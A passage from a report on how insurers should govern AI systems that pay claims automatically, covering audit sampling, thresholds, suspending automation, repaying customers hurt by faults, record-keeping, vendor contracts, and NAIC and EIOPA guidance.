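The group therefore needs its own sample. There are only 120 such payments a month, so the insurer could audit all of them and reach 300 during the third month. Other small groups, such as owners of mobile homes or customers of a newly acquired insurer, also need their own samples.

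An insurer that tests many groups will also pass some by luck. If it tests ten groups whose true error rates are all just over 1%, there is about a 40% chance that at least one produces 300 clean audits. Lonkar therefore requires stronger evidence from each group when an insurer tests several.

### What should tighten a threshold

Audit results apply only to the system and the claims that produced them. If a vendor updates its model halfway through a 300-claim audit, the insurer has audited only 150 claims from each version, and finding no errors in 150 claims supports an upper limit on the error rate no lower than 2%.

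The insurer should decide in advance which changes will restrict the automatic path:

| Change | First response |
|---|---|
| New model version | Return to silent running, then to limited release |
| New policy wording | Send every claim under the new wording to adjusters until the system has matched enough of their checked decisions |
| Catastrophe surge | Lower the value limit and audit more claims from the event |
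| More reopened claims or complaints | Read those files and double the audit sample for that claim type |
| Gap between groups of claimants | Have people check the affected group's payments and look for the cause |
| Change in fraud | Increase the random checks and refer claims at a lower fraud score |

Lonkar would require another test after a switch to a new model or a change to the instructions given to the model, the way software prepares images, or the threshold itself.

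An insurer that gives its claims agent more time, new tools or wider permissions is in effect using a different system, even if the model is the same. Edin Imsirovic of AM Best, a credit rating agency for insurers, gave US regulators an example from cybersecurity in August 2026, according to minutes published by NAIC (2026). When the UK's AI Security Institute raised the computing budget for models attempting simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text that models process), performance improved by 59% with no retraining.

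The warning signs are often noisy. An insurer that usually gets four complaints a month about automatic payments will get eight or more about one month in 20 by chance. It should still investigate when this happens, because extra audits are cheap and it can stop them if they find nothing. A change in the incoming claims, such as more blurred photographs, is also a reason to audit more claims, but it does not prove that accuracy has fallen.

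A gap in error rates between groups is harder to handle. Suppose audits show that the system underpays 1% of claims filed in English and 4% of those filed in Spanish. If the insurer sent all the Spanish claims to adjusters before paying, those customers would wait longer because of the insurer's error. The insurer can instead immediately pay the amount the system calculates, then have an adjuster check whether more is owed.

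Imsirovic told the regulators to check whether monitoring leads an insurer to adjust a threshold, limit a model's use or add human review. In his view, a dashboard that never leads to any change is weak evidence of good governance.

### Who may loosen one

Any adjuster should be able to ask for a tighter threshold, and a claims manager should be able to impose one the same day. Loosening a threshold should require approval from both the head of claims and someone who gains nothing from more automation, such as the chief actuary or the head of compliance. A manager whose bonus depends on the share of claims settled automatically should have no vote.

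Insurers should base the decision to change a threshold on the claims that the change would release from human review. Suppose an insurer wants to lower its minimum confidence score from 95% to 93%. Adjusters already handle the claims that score between the two, so the insurer can have them decide a random sample of 300 without seeing the system's proposals. If the system was wrong on 12, its error rate in the sample is 4%, and with 95% confidence the true rate is below about 6.4%.

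The earlier cost formula allows automatic payment at an error rate of up to 7% when a mistake would cost $1,000, so the insurer could accept the lower score for those claims. For a $1,500 mistake, it allows only 5.3%, so the minimum score should stay at 95%. The insurer should also check that errors are no more common in one group than in others, and then begin with a limited release.

Approval to loosen a threshold should expire, say after six months, unless new audits support it. Without an expiry date, a temporary change made after a storm can easily become permanent.

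### Suspending automation

The insurer needs to be able to stop automatic payments within minutes, for one claim type or for all of them. A useful stop sends new claims to adjusters, holds payments that the system has approved but not yet sent, and preserves the records. Sending payments in batches every few hours, rather than instantly, gives the insurer time to stop some of them.

Lonkar recommends being able to return to the last approved combination of model and rules. This is possible only if the insurer or its vendor has kept the old version running or can restore it quickly. Going back would not help if a new kind of fraud or a change in policy wording caused the problem, because the old version would handle it no better.

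The insurer must also have enough people to take over if the system is shut down. If the system pays 200 claims a day and an adjuster needs 15 minutes for each, a shutdown adds 50 hours of work a day, enough for more than six adjusters. Mary Block, a Vermont regulator, compared planning for such a shutdown to planning for the sudden loss of a key employee. An insurer can practice by turning off automation for one claim type for a day each year.

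### Finding and repaying everyone affected

Suppose an update on May 3 makes the system subtract the deductible from each invoice rather than once from the whole claim. A customer with a $250 deductible sends a $900 invoice for a floor and a $400 invoice from a plumber. The insurer owes $1,050, but the system pays $800.

If 4% of automatic claims have two invoices, the fault affects about 240 customers a month and costs them $60,000. A monthly audit of 300 payments would contain about 12 of these claims, so the insurer should find the fault quickly. A fault that affects only six customers a month has about a one in four chance of appearing in the sample. For faults that rare, the insurer also depends on complaints, reopened claims and adjusters who notice something odd.

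Once someone finds the fault, the insurer should suspend automatic payment of claims with several invoices and then work out when the problem began. The update probably caused it, but the insurer should also test claims from before May 3, in case the update only made an older fault more common.

Next, it searches every claim the faulty version handled, including those customers never questioned and those adjusters later completed. It recalculates each payment with the corrected rule. People should check a sample of the results and a sample of the claims the search did not flag, because a search that looks only for two invoices would miss two bills scanned into one file.

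The insurer should then pay each customer the difference with interest, without asking for a new claim or a promise not to sue. If it only sent a letter inviting customers to apply, many who never noticed the $250 would go unpaid. Lemonade repaid customers directly after its premium error in Pennsylvania. Direct repayment is easier when the insurer already has customers' payment details. If the same fault led to overpayments, the insurer should normally bear that loss, because the customers had no reason to doubt the amount.

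Finally, the insurer adds these claims to its replay set so that every future version has to get them right. It should also tell its regulator, who may know of other insurers that use the same software.

### Records that can reconstruct a decision

An insurer can do this search only if it knows which model version handled each claim. Rerunning today's model on an old file is not enough, because the model may have changed and a language model can give different answers to the same file.

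Lonkar's list of records, adapted to claims, includes:

- the original documents, with a digital fingerprint that reveals any later change
- the versions of the model, its instructions, the policy wording and the routing rule
- each fact the system extracted, and where in the documents it found it
- the scores, the thresholds in force that day and the result of each test
- the decision and the reason for it
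- anything a person later changed, and when

PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* reports that US regulators are looking at systems' change histories and whether a company can audit and explain an outcome. An insurer can test itself by having someone outside the claims department reconstruct ten randomly chosen payments from the previous year.

### Responsibility for vendors' systems

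An insurer owes its customers the right payment even if a vendor's software calculated the amount. But the insurer may not know when the vendor changes the model, and may not be allowed to examine how it works.

The contract should therefore require the vendor to give notice before any update that could affect decisions, and let the insurer keep using the old version while it tests the new one. It should also give the insurer access to the decision records and require the vendor to cooperate with regulators. Imsirovic warned that testing rights and notice of updates can be much harder to obtain than controls an insurer can set up itself. Small insurers probably have the most difficulty, because they have little bargaining power.

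An insurer that cannot get notice can still detect many changes by running the same 200 test claims through the vendor's system every night and comparing the answers with the previous night's. If several answers change at once, the vendor has probably updated something, and the insurer can pause payments until it finds out what changed.

A vendor's mistake can also affect many insurers at once. Each insurer sees only its own claims, so regulators are better placed to notice that several companies have the same problem.

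### What US regulators ask for

In December 2023, NAIC adopted a model bulletin on insurers' use of AI. It takes effect in a state only when that state's insurance department issues its own version, as about half the states have done. The bulletin requires insurers to have written programs for governing AI, according to NAIC's *Statement from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners*. KFF reports that it applies to decisions that AI makes or supports, and that regulators may ask for evidence of validation, testing and continuing audits, including for vendors' systems.

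The treatment of vendors was an issue from the beginning. Insurance Journal's *NAIC Releases Highly Anticipated Draft Model Bulletin on Insurers’ AI Use* (2023) noted that under the draft, vendors were expected to accept inspection by 50 state insurance departments. Under the adopted bulletin, insurers should include audit rights and cooperation with regulators in their vendor contracts where appropriate and available, so an insurer can still use a vendor that refuses both.

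The NAIC's questionnaire for examining insurers' AI systems is called the AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, formerly the AI Systems Evaluation Tool. The four parts of the August 2026 draft cover how many AI systems the insurer uses and for what, how it governs them, details of its high-risk models, and the data behind them.

Several questions are relevant to automatic claims payment. Insurers must say whether a person is involved, how they find and resolve errors, and whether they cut staff when they introduced the system. For each high-risk model, they must give the version number, the date of the last test, and any regulatory action over it, including orders to repay customers.

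Letting the insurer set its own criteria for high-risk models is a weakness, because it could rate a system as low-risk for paying only small claims, even though one fault in that system can affect thousands of people. Regulators can partly address this by asking for the insurer's full list of models, a request that the new draft makes explicit.

Trade groups heavily criticized the project before the pilot began (Hilton, 2025, *NAIC’s 2026 AI evaluation pilot moves ahead as industry balks*). Twelve states have tested the questionnaire since March 2026, some in examinations they had already planned and others in more general inquiries (NAIC, 2026, *Meeting Summary Report*). The official leading the project expected the companies the states chose would have to take part, according to minutes of a February meeting (NAIC, 2026).

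The results NAIC published in August concern the questionnaire, not the accuracy of insurers' systems. NAIC's *AI Risk Evaluation Supplement* summary lists clearer definitions of risk and materiality, a definition of AI agents, and new questions about explaining decisions and overseeing vendors' models. Regulators planned to consider a final version at NAIC's fall meeting in mid-November.

Some states go further. California requires health insurers to periodically assess and revise their AI review tools, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect such tools at any time. In November 2026, California's insurance department asked insurers about their use of AI and planned a public workshop, according to Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026).

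### The European opinion

EIOPA's 2025 opinion on AI governance, which covers most private claims handling, is addressed to the national authorities that supervise insurers in the EU. It explains how those authorities should apply existing insurance law to AI and creates no new legal duties.

EIOPA wants controls to match the risk, which depends partly on how many customers a system affects and how independently it acts. A tool that summarizes claims for adjusters therefore needs less testing than one that pays claims. Insurers should monitor a system's accuracy, keep the records needed to reproduce its results, and give customers a way to complain and obtain redress. Insurers remain responsible for systems they buy from vendors.

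Neither NAIC nor EIOPA sets a maximum error rate or a minimum audit sample. An insurer that has audited 50 automatic payments and one that has audited 3,000 can both tell a supervisor that they test their systems. Supervisors can tell them apart by asking how many payments each insurer audited, how it chose them, how many were wrong, and what it changed as a result.
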